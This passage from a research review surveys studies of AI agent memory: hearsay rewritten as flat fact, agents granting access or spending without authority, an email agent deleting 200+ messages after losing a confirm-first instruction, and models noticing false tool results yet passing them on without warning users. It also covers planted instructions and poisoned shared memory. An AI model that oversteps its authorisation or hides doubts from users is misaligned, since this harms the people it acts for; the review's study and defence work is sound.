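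In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave this puzzle, with various rules, to eleven language models or model settings. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, are all now old. All eleven proposed more sequences that fitted their current guess than sequences that contradicted it. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, it tried about seven fitting sequences for each contradicting one. Models that tried more contradicting sequences tended to find the rule more often.

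Prompts borrowed from psychology reduced the bias in models that reasoned before answering. One prompt told the model to take a property of its last sequence and try the opposite. Another asked it to work out two complementary rules at once. The average success rate across these six models rose from 42% to 56%. Models that answered without reasoning gained less, and the two-rule prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's success in that mode from 33% to 10%. Reasoning alone raised the success of all three Qwen3 models but did not remove the bias, since they tried an even smaller share of contradicting sequences.

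This resembles what happens with memory entries, since in both cases the model starts from its own idea and chooses tests based on it. Nakayashiki considers his results consistent with this tendency but does not claim that it caused them. The comparison is imperfect. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a test that fits a guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower than the guess. Checking a memory entry is often like this, because the source record may contradict an entry that supports the model's idea.

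An alternative explanation is that a definite warning with figures looks settled, so the agent sees no need to check it. The large effect of deleting the warning seems to support this, but the deletion also makes the discount look like a good idea. Some agents may then have planned to offer one and checked the entry for that reason. In the follow-up, models pursuing the onboarding plan checked the discount entry in only about 10% of episodes even though it contained no warning, which shows that an agent's plan can be enough on its own to make checking rare. Looking settled may still make a warning less likely to be checked, but testing this would require varying the warning while holding the agent's plan fixed.

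### Naming a record or giving a reason

If agents tend to check what supports their plan, a memory system could direct them to other entries. The follow-up tested three versions of a short priority note within the memory. The first gave only the identifier of the discount entry. The second was a request to check a record that could invalidate a direction the agent was not planning to take, which in this store meant the same entry. The third gave this reason, followed by the identifier in brackets.

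The table shows how often each model used its one check on the discount entry. Each figure comes from 20 or 40 episodes. The last column for the first six models comes from a later run. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are other Claude models that the follow-up added.

| Model | No instruction | Identifier | Reason | Reason and identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
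| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5% | 15% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 33% | 33% | 43% | 0% |

The GPT-5.6 models followed every version. Opus 5 always followed the reason on its own, but almost never when the identifier appeared next to it. Haiku 4.5 became more likely to comply when the identifier was added. Across nine models from OpenAI, which developed the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and other companies, the reason outperformed the identifier by only 7.2 percentage points, which did not meet the standard Nakayashiki had set beforehand.

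Small changes in wording could matter as much as the choice between a reason and an identifier. When the reason referred to a direction "not currently in your plan", Opus 5 checked the discount entry in 7 of 40 episodes, down from 40 of 40 with the original wording. Fable 5 followed both versions.

In the generated scenarios, too, adding the identifier made some models check the intended entry less often. Opus 5 checked it in 286 of 288 episodes with the reason alone and in 167 with both the reason and the identifier, while Fable 5.1 fell from 285 to 48. Haiku 4.5 again did better with both, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did equally well either way.

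Nakayashiki does not know why the identifier has this effect. When Opus 5 had a second check, it used it on the intended entry in 24 of 25 episodes, so it had not dismissed the instruction completely. With one check, Opus 5 followed the instruction in only 1 of 25 episodes, but it did so in all 25 when told that the operator had set the instruction and that it should follow it. That addition combines a source, a command and extra emphasis, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

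Following the instruction can also change the decision. When the warning was out of date, giving the reason raised Opus 5's rate of correct decisions by 100 percentage points but lowered Fable 5.1's by 32 points. In that run, Fable 5.1 also checked the discount entry less often with the instruction, in 2 of 25 episodes instead of 12. A priority note that works well with one model may therefore lead to worse decisions with another, so anyone adding one to a memory system should test the exact wording on the model that will read it.

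### Using past incidents to choose checks

In incident response, an old report can help an agent choose what to check even when the report's conclusion no longer applies. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent for diagnosing faults in large computer systems, examines what recurring incidents have in common. An engineer could reuse an earlier investigation's request routes, useful comparisons and checks that distinguished one cause from another, but not its details of the affected service, recent changes or source of the traffic.

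The note about 3 March is therefore useful to the on-call agent mainly because it points to the copying log. The agent should query that log again for the current outage. An empty result would count against the old explanation only if the query covered the right machine and period and the agent had permission to see the records.

Agents do not always complete this last step, even without an old report to mislead them. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing cloud faults, describes an agent that correctly blamed a mismatch between a service's settings and the labels on the programs behind it, but never retrieved the labels. In another example, an agent tested a connection on the wrong port and could then mistake the resulting failure for a symptom of the fault. The benchmark does not estimate how common such cases are.

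## How wording gives a memory authority

Until an agent opens the source record, it can judge a memory entry only by its text and any labels attached to it. A memory system usually writes that text, and may make the original remark sound more certain than it was. Kwon's June 2026 experiments show the effect on an agent that controls access to a company's systems. The agent sees a request and a memory entry about the clearance of a fictional employee, Alice, and must grant, deny or escalate the request. The clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. In most of the tests, Alice is a viewer but the entry lists her as an admin.

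### From a remark to a record

One of the planted remarks, made in passing in a chatty message about a broken coffee machine, is that Alice "made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Consolidation produces entries like this because each one has to make sense outside its conversation. The model drops the surrounding chat and the fact that a user made the remark, and it replaces "last Friday", which would soon be meaningless, with a calendar date. The result reads like an official record, and a later agent cannot tell that nobody confirmed the promotion. In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues note that without a stored source, later verification can examine only an entry's surface.

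Mem0 and LangMem, a similar library, turned every planted remark into a flat statement, while a control store that kept each message word for word did this to none of them. Four different models did much the same when they wrote mem0's entries, so the cause was the rewriting rather than one particular model.

The scoring partly explains the contrast between 100% and 0%. A record was not counted if it named a speaker, and the control store always named one. The planted remarks were also casual but contained no words such as "probably", so they mainly tested whether a store drops the speaker. Kwon tried openly uncertain remarks on Zep, a service that stores facts as a network of relationships. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact in 12 attempts, but in 11 of 12 it turned a "rumor has it" remark about a promotion into a plain statement.

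*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one set of tests, small, older open models gave claims more authority than their sources allowed in 96–100% of cases. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower average rate of 17.8% with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its test claims came from sources with no power to decide the matter, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. The models kept the claim's status in 8.2% of cases and left the claim out in 74.0%, so they upgraded about two thirds of the claims they stored. When they were required to keep the claim, the upgrade rate rose to 55.8% of cases. Telling them to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty as well reduced it to 9.9%.

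### Flat claims and hedges

Kwon tested which part of the wording matters by putting seven versions of the false claim directly into the prompt. Some named a source, and some contained a *hedge*, a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain. The table shows the share of requests that each of the five models, all now old, granted without authority.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
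|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, "a user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "A user thinks" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

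All five models in the first row scored 0.81 because they responded in the same way to the same 72 requests, run at temperature 0. About 58 of the requests needed editor or admin clearance, which the false claim would cover and Alice's real clearance would not. The models granted all of those and refused the requests that needed owner clearance, so each scored 58 ÷ 72. The score therefore depends on the mix of requests and is not the probability that a model believed the claim. When Kwon tested the three levels above viewer equally often, the same behaviour produced 0.67, because the agents granted requests at two of the three levels.

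When Alice was really an admin but a flat entry listed her as a viewer, the three models tested wrongly denied every request that an admin could make and a viewer could not. A tendency to grant access therefore does not fully explain the models' errors. In a second task, an agent also relied on flat claims and approved expenses based on an inflated budget figure, although hedges reduced the errors less consistently there.

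Some hedges had little effect. "Alice is reportedly an admin" led to as many access grants as the unhedged statement on four of the five models, and nearly as many on Llama. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the uncertainty in its written reasons for 18 of the 19 such grants examined, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama mentioned it in none of theirs. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, discounted most hearsay.

### Whether agents respond to the source

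Kwon concludes that agents obey the confidence of a claim and not its source. The table supports only the narrower conclusion that the models evidently did not need a source, not that they ignored sources. The flat statement already obtained every grant that admin clearance allows, so adding an impressive source could not increase the number. Only a weaker source could have made a difference, and "a user states" did reduce Haiku 4.5's grants.

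Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested the effect of source more directly. Five older open models chose the next action in 450 tasks. Each prompt contained enough good evidence to choose correctly, a policy on which sources counted, and one added claim marked as trusted or untrusted. Changing only this marker altered 5.4% of decisions when the claim conflicted with the right answer and 1.7% when the claim supported it. For conflicting claims, switching the marker from trusted to untrusted changed 4.0% of decisions from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

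The models therefore took the source into account, usually in the right direction, but untrusted claims still had some influence. Adding a conflicting claim marked as untrusted raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%. The effects were probably small partly because the prompt always included the right evidence. Kwon's agents had only the note and no policy about sources, so they had less reason to treat a user's statement as inadequate.

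Naming a memory's source in ordinary prose seems to reduce unauthorised actions slightly, even without other evidence. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, agents took such actions in 50.3% of cases when the memory omitted its source and 40.5% when it included it.

A memory's date may affect how much a model relies on it more than its source does. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models by giving them an outdated note alongside the current value. An official-sounding source increased reliance on the note by 11–14 percentage points. Dating the note later than the current value increased it by 52 and 56 points on the two larger models, and a one-day difference was enough. Removing the heading that identified the text as notes also increased reliance, by 23–39 points. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to current agents,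 but they suggest that a date added during consolidation could increase reliance on an entry more than an official-sounding source would.

### Permissions that change without an attacker

An entry can gain false authority without anyone planting it. Kwon wrote long conversations that mentioned early on that Alice was an admin. In one version, a later message in the same conversation reported that she had lost the role. mem0 and LangMem updated their records, and Sonnet 4.6 made no unauthorised grants. In the other version, Alice had been an admin but lost the role in a session that the memory system was not given. Both products kept the promotion as an unqualified fact, and the agent granted 11 of 16 requests (0.69) with mem0 and 12 of 16 (0.75) with LangMem. This difference is too small to show that either product is safer.

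Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied changing permissions on a larger scale. One model kept a memory of who could do what, and another acted on that memory alone. In one case, an approver let a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limited the permission to lunches. A later purchasing record, which had no authority to change permissions, listed the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The first model widened the stored permission to include refreshments, so a $6,000 order for them appeared to be allowed.

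When the first model updated structured records session by session, the second model carried out an average of 27.7% of unauthorised requests, compared with 0.8% when the first model wrote the records once from the full history. When the memory wrongly showed an action as permitted, the second model took it in 99.0% of trials. These errors occurred because the models that wrote the memory had either accepted a restatement from somebody without authority or failed to record a real change.

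Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three sessions reduced unauthorised actions to 4.3%, but later updates could corrupt it again. In a small purchasing test, the rate was 2.5% when the last rebuild came after the misleading statements and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the last rebuild. Repeated rewriting can also damage stored lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that some agents eventually performed worse than they did without memory.

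A similar loss has caused damage in real use. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 newspaper report about an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The instruction disappeared when the software compressed the conversation, and the agent deleted more than 200 messages that its owner had only wanted it to review.

### Suggestions recorded as decisions

Ward's agent acted on a decision he had never made. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* shows how an assistant's suggestions can also be recorded as the user's preferences. In one test conversation, the assistant recommended audiobooks read by their authors over those read by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport expires. LangMem recorded that the user prefers author-narrated audiobooks. When the user later requested another audiobook, all four models tested followed this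 supposed preference without asking.

The table breaks down the same researchers' audit of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, cited earlier on how often stored entries are wrong. It covers proposals that the user had ignored.

| Agent | Model | Ignored proposals kept | Of those kept, recorded as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Qwen3.8-Flash | 65% | 97% |
| OpenJarvis | Qwen3.8-Flash | 41% | 98% |
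| Hermes | DeepSeek-Flash | 22% | 86% |
| OpenJarvis | DeepSeek-Flash | 29% | 100% |

"Confirmed" here includes proposals recorded as facts about the user. The last column covers only proposals that reached memory. Multiplying the two columns shows that 19–63% of all ignored proposals were recorded as confirmed. Turning memory on made the agents carry out ignored proposals more often, by 11–14 percentage points with Qwen and 4–6 with DeepSeek.

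An agent should act on a proposal if the user accepted it and ask if the user ignored it. Even with the full conversation in the prompt, the four models got both cases right in only 3–14% of pairs. Stating whether the user had accepted helped more. Compared with memory that contained only the proposals, it raised Qwen's score from 9% to 34% and DeepSeek's from 7% to 41%, though Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite barely improved.

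The researchers then added a ledger that recorded who had proposed each arrangement, whether the user had accepted it and where it applied. Software checked the ledger and the original dialogue before the agent took a consequential action. With LangMem as the memory system, this reduced unauthorised actions from 44% to 8% for Qwen and from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek.

### Warning labels

A simpler remedy is to mark an entry as unverified. Kwon tried this with false and true notes about clearance. The table shows how often an agent wrongly granted a request despite the label, and how often the label made an agent escalate a request it could have decided correctly.

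| Model | False note, no label: wrongful grants | False note, label: wrongful grants | True note, label: needless escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The label helped Sonnet 4.6 the most here, but the least when mem0 had written the record. In that case, Sonnet 4.6's rate of wrongful grants fell only from 0.72 to 0.52, while Llama's fell to 0.28. Kwon suggests that a label next to a confident sentence is easy to ignore, and recommends making the sentence itself tentative. Instructing the memory writer to preserve the user's doubt reduced wrongful grants from 0.45 to 0.10 without weakening entries based on confident statements, but this cannot stop an attacker who writes a confident lie.

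In this test, the true and false notes carried the same label, so the label could not help an agent tell them apart. Zhan and colleagues found the same problem with a general warning that memory may be distorted or unreliable. The warning lowered unauthorised actions from 50.3% to 26.2%, but authorised ones fell almost as much, from 49.4% to 26.1%. Labels recording whether each entry's source could authorise the action cut unauthorised actions to 5.8% and raised authorised ones to 53.9%. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception and still took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions.

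*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested labels on newer models in November. An agent doing office work read documents containing planted instructions and false details, such as a wrong bank account for a supplier, and later handled requests that depended on them. Without labels, the planted items caused a wrong action in 2% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. With labels showing each entry's source and trust level, the rate was 0–1% on four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was still 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama.

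The models differed mainly when no trusted entry was available. In all 990 cases where both a trusted and an untrusted entry were available and the model used one, it chose the trusted entry. When the request was to take an action and only untrusted entries were available, Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Haiku 5.5 never used them, while Llama used them in 347 of 349 cases.

Consolidation can also cause trusted information to be labelled untrusted. When the memory system merged a user's answer with an untrusted entry on the same subject, the combined entry became untrusted and the agent asked again. In tests without planted items, 55 of Sonnet 5.5's 130 exchanges with the user were about something the user had already told it. Software that kept trusted and untrusted entries apart and required confirmation before acting on untrusted ones prevented this. It also blocked every planted item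 on five models, and all but 5% on Llama, where the simulated user approved some bad requests. Motwani's planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

### Distrust and a second source

Kwon's stronger instruction to distrust the note stopped the agents from deciding at all. The difference between a label and an instruction was clearest in Qwen-2.5-72B. When the notes were true, it decided every request despite the label but escalated every request when given the instruction. These escalations don't show poor judgment, because the instruction told the model to escalate any decision that depended on the note.

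Adding a staff directory restored correct decisions. Kwon reports that the agents also followed the directory when the note was a plain statement with no warning to distrust it, so the improvement came from the second source and not from the warning. But the agents were told to verify the note against the directory, so it is unclear whether they would have consulted it unprompted. The directory was also correct by design, and an outdated one could have misled them as the note did.

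The second source has to be separate from the memory entry. All five models obeyed false entries that included invented confirmations from the IT department, the HR department or a security audit. An incident note labeled "verified against the copying log" would likewise give the on-call agent no new evidence, so the agent would still have to query the log.

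## What agents do with the evidence a check returns

Opening the source record helps only if the agent then changes its decision to match the record. In Nakayashiki's primary run, all 32 agents that opened the record withdrawing the discount warning decided correctly. In other studies, models shown correct evidence often kept to the old memory. When the evidence was false, models often followed it and gave up answers they had got right without it.

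### Evidence that does not mention the memory

*STALE*, the benchmark that includes the cyclist with a broken leg, has 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark undermines an earlier one without openly correcting it. Unrelated conversations surround the two remarks in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments). Models tested without a memory product had both remarks in the prompt, so failed retrieval does not explain their wrong answers.

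Each scenario comes with three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the old fact is true, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third asks for something ordinary, such as a commuting plan for the week, and mentions neither remark.

In half of the table's columns, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines a different fact, as in the example of the broken leg and cycling. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

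| System | Same fact: direct | Same fact: old fact assumed | Same fact: ordinary request | Related fact: direct | Related fact: old fact assumed | Related fact: ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |

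Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026 and since replaced, had the best score of any existing model or memory product. It recognised 92% of the outdated facts when asked directly but rejected only 30% of the questions that assumed they were still true. It also did worse on all three kinds of question when it had to infer that one change invalidated a related fact.

Some of these failures are debatable. A bicycle may need maintenance even if its owner has a broken leg, and a model could take a question that assumes the user cycles every day to mean that they have started again. In another scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is supposed to infer that they have moved, though they might be on holiday. Experts reviewed every scenario, but the direct questions about a single fact are probably the clearest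 evidence, and GPT-5.4 answered only 35% of even those correctly.

LightMem, a memory system, often retrieved the new remark without using it. It found the remark for 77.5% of the direct questions, but GPT-4o-mini still answered 56.1% of those wrongly. The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. The related old entry was among the three most similar entries in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current.

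The researchers built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this decision when new information arrives. A model looks for old entries that the new information might affect, including entries about other parts of the user's life, and keeps each one, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or uncertain. The answering model treats only the active entries as current. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through gains on direct questions and questions that assumed the old fact. On ordinary requests, it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system.

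### Listing the evidence before answering

A model that reads several retrieved statements has to find the relevant ones, work out which is current, ignore what it learned in training and write an answer. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) tests whether separating these jobs helps. It uses a benchmark of numbered facts in which the prompt states that higher numbers are newer. The newer facts are deliberately false, so the model has to ignore its own knowledge.

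For each question, a keyword search retrieved ten facts. In one version, gpt-4o-mini, now an old model, read them and answered directly. In the other, it listed every fact that matched the question, along with the fact's number, and a short program picked the one with the highest number. With the same search results, average accuracy rose from 67.2% to 78.0%, and from 61% to 82% with the largest memory, of 262,000 tokens.

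Most of the improvement came from writing out the relevant facts before choosing, rather than from using a program to compare the numbers. When the same model, instead of the program, picked from the list, it averaged 76.0% and also reached 82% with the largest memory. The two versions also differed in their instructions, output format and temperature, so the experiment does not show which of these changes mattered most.

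The method did less well on questions that require several facts in sequence. With the largest memory, it answered 27% of them using gpt-4o-mini and 41% using gpt-4o, though the best previously published result was 7%. An error at the first step usually made the later steps wrong too. On 45 questions about updated facts in more realistic conversations, the list gave no advantage. It produced 26 correct answers, and the direct method produced 29. Choosing the newest value is wrong when someone asks about an earlier one, such as when an engineer asks whether the backup was complete on 3 March.

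### Memory that is worse than none

An outdated entry can do harm even when the current information is also available, because the agent may retrieve and follow the old entry. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured this harm by storing which tool had worked for each kind of task and then, without notice, changing which tool worked. They ran a similar test with user preferences. An *append-only* memory keeps every entry active. TEPA, the system they propose, files entries by subject, counts the later results that support or contradict each one, and archives an entry once recent results mostly contradict it. The table shows success rates after the change.

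| Test | No memory | Append-only memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Tools run on real files | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | 87.2% |

A short calculation explains how memory can be worse than none. Suppose an outdated entry reaches the prompt with probability *p*, and the agent follows it with probability *q*. Keeping the entry then costs at least *p* × *q* in accuracy compared with removing it. If the entries that still hold improve accuracy by *b*, the memory as a whole does harm when

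*p* × *q* > *b*

For example, if an outdated note appears in 80% of the relevant prompts and the agent follows it half the time, the loss is 40 percentage points. Keeping the memory as it is would be justified only if the remaining notes gained more than that.

The agents in these three tests were fixed programs, not language models, so the figures do not show how often a model would follow an outdated entry. TEPA also discovers that an entry is outdated by acting on it and failing, and most of its errors came in the first few attempts after each change. That is tolerable when the result is a failed file operation, but an on-call agent that learned this way might close the shop several times before it discarded a false note about the backup. One query to the copying log could prevent this. Over the whole preference test, TEPA did no better than an agent with no memory.

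### Why explicit corrections work better

These results are compatible with Nakayashiki's, in which supplying the current record led to 145 correct decisions out of 150, because his agents had much less to work out. They received a short record that concerned one of their memory entries and stated that the finding no longer stood. *STALE* provides no such record. Its models have to connect two distant remarks, infer that one undermines the other, and apply that conclusion to a question that may suggest the opposite.

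Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast between explicit and implicit changes. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions from a small memory in which the new facts were stated outright, overwriting the old value scored 89.0%, the same as TEPA, while an append-only memory scored 58.3%. When the working tool changed without notice, overwriting did no better than the append-only memory, because there was no new value to write until the agent happened to succeed with a different tool. The experiment with lists also fits, since gpt-4o-mini could usually pick the newest fact once it was given the candidates.

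Newer models may account for part of the difference, since most of the six models in Nakayashiki's primary run came out after those tested on *STALE*. The six also had a few short records to read instead of a long history.

The on-call agent's task lies between the two. The copying log might show a four-minute delay on 3 March and normal copying ever since, but it would contain no reference to the incident note. The agent has to recognise that this delay is the breakdown described in the note. A revised incident report headed "replaces the note of 3 March" would be easier to use. People who correct a source record can help later agents by naming the entries that the correction affects. An agent's success with labelled corrections is weak evidence that it will cope with raw data.

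### False results from tools

The evidence discussed so far has been correct. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues, whose adoption and override rates appear in the section on measurement, reported tests of how 14 models respond to incorrect results from three tools. For web search, another model rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as that the former chancellor Olaf Scholz is Germany's current one. For document summaries, the agent relied on a report from a sub-agent, a second model that read the document for it, and the report contained one false claim in place of a main point. For arithmetic, the agent ran code, and the software multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor.

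| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models adopted answers from altered search results most often, 76.6% of the time, for facts that change quickly. Trusting a search engine on such facts is often sensible, because a model's training data may be out of date. But models still adopted the altered answers 59.7% of the time for facts that never change. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered Albert II when given altered search results. In 12.6% of cases, models adopted an answer taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" when asked for the chancellor's name.

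Agents adopted wrong results less often when the error was obvious. In the arithmetic test, they adopted 56.3% of wrong results that kept the correct sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. Adoption also seemed to depend on where the result came from. Six models adopted the wrong number in 40.2% of cases when their own code returned it and in 1.8% when the user stated it. However, the agents had no code tool when the user stated the number, so they may have done the sum themselves.

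The models in the main set are mostly small or inexpensive. A smaller test covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, each of which answered 90 of the search questions once. When these models saw the false answer, they adopted it 49–59% of the time, and their override rates were 33–40%. The override rates are imprecise (the 95% interval for Sonnet 5 runs from 14% to 55%), but stronger models were clearly susceptible too.

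Reports from sub-agents are the closest of the three to memory entries, since both are short accounts of something the agent reading them has not seen. In a further test, a sub-agent reported on a long document, and one altered sentence pointed to the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Seven models chose that answer in 94.7% of cases. They had no access to the document, so accepting the report was hardly careless.

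Errors also accumulate when a task needs more than one tool. Six models had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation. They were right more than 98% of the time when both tools returned correct results, but only 20–26% of the time when both returned errors.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Some agents noticed that a result looked wrong and repeated it anyway. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false arithmetic result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Only 12 of their 528 final answers warned the user. Across all the models, 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning. Excluding Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned unusually often, the figure was 1.5%.

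Many agents also made extra tool calls after receiving a false result, especially when running code. Rerunning the code produced the same distorted number because the software applied the same factor every time. The repeated checks might look careful in a log, even though rerunning the code could not reveal the error.

For three open models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity after the first code result to distinguish correct outputs from false ones almost perfectly. Adjusting that activity to make the models more suspicious generally reduced adoption but improved accuracy little. The strongest adjustment made the models less accurate even when the tool was right.

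### Asking the agent to verify

Yang and colleagues added one instruction to the prompts of six models, asking them to compare tool results with what they already knew, to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, or to disclose any conflict to the user. Each cell of the table shows the adoption rate for false results, followed by accuracy when the results were correct.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code execution |
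|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption the most for search and sub-agents, but it also made them reject correct information. The instruction to verify did not cause these rejections, but it helped only a little in search, probably because further searches also returned altered results. It could help more on the open web, where a second search might find a page with the right answer. Its effect also varied between models. For GPT-5.4 nano, it lowered adoption by 29 percentage points in arithmetic but had no detectable benefit in search.

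Labelling false search results as low-reliability reduced their adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, and labelling them as highly reliable left it almost unchanged at 74.9%. Extra training didn't help much either. The most effective method, which rewarded models for preferring answers that did not adopt a false result, reduced adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the results were correct.

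### False entries in a shared memory

When agents share a memory, one agent can use another's mistake as evidence. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this process in fictional scenarios. Six agents read documents over six rounds and propose statements, and a filter selects which ones enter the shared memory. Another model then answers a question from that memory. In one scenario, one agent reads that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another reads that it has appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, an official register confirms Kyle.

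When the memory contained one false statement and no true one on the subject, the answering model gave the false value in 98% of 553 tests. The rate was 97–99% for each of the four models, Claude Opus 5 and three small open models. The model had no way to check the statement, so this was not uncritical acceptance. Its prompt described the memory as vetted and limited it to that memory. The result shows what happens to a later agent that has only the shared memory to go on.

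The model was much less likely to give only the false value when it also saw a true statement. With one false statement and at least one true one, it gave only the false value in 15% of 160 tests and both values in another 29%. Opus 5 mentioned the false value in 16% of its tests and Qwen3.5-9B in 60%. With three or more false statements beside a true one, the rate of giving only the false value rose to 42%, though from just 24 tests. All the tests with both kinds of statement came from scenarios like the one about the county board, so the official confirmation may explain part of the effect.

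Li and colleagues also ran several filters, including the consistency check from A-MemGuard, an existing system. The check compares a proposed statement with its cited sources and with similar entries in memory. The false statements agreed with their sources, which were wrong, so the check rejected at most 1% of them with three of the four models and 18% with Llama-3.1-8B. When Opus 5 ran the agents, the check let through every false statement but held back about half of everything the agents proposed, including a third of the true statements.

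When a rule admitted only recent, uncontradicted statements from official sources, the answering model gave a false value in 6–9% of tests, compared with 32–47% when everything was admitted. But the rule relied on each source's label. It admitted none of the false statements that were reworded and copied from one web page to another. When the copy carried the label of an official register, however, the answering model gave the false value in 70% of tests.

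Counting independent sources did not solve the problem either. The researchers gave one filter perfect information about which documents were copies, which no real filter would have, and required two independent sources for each statement. The filter rejected every statement backed only by copies, whether true or false. When there was a second independent source, it admitted true statements in 90% of cases and false ones in 95%, because independent sources can both be wrong.

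Agents in these teams often repeated one another. When Opus 5's agents could no longer read the shared memory, they proposed 2.2 statements per run instead of 8.3, but the number of false statements that entered memory barely changed, at 27 instead of 28. Reading the memory had mainly led them to restate what was there, which makes a statement look better supported without adding evidence.

### What a check can establish when the source is wrong

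Comparing a memory entry with its source record can expose a mistake made when writing the entry or a change in the record since then. If the entry accurately copies a record that was wrong from the start, the check will confirm the entry. If the entry is right and the record is wrong, checking can do harm. An agent that always sides with the source is wrong as often as the source is, so checking improves its decisions only if the source is more reliable than the memory.

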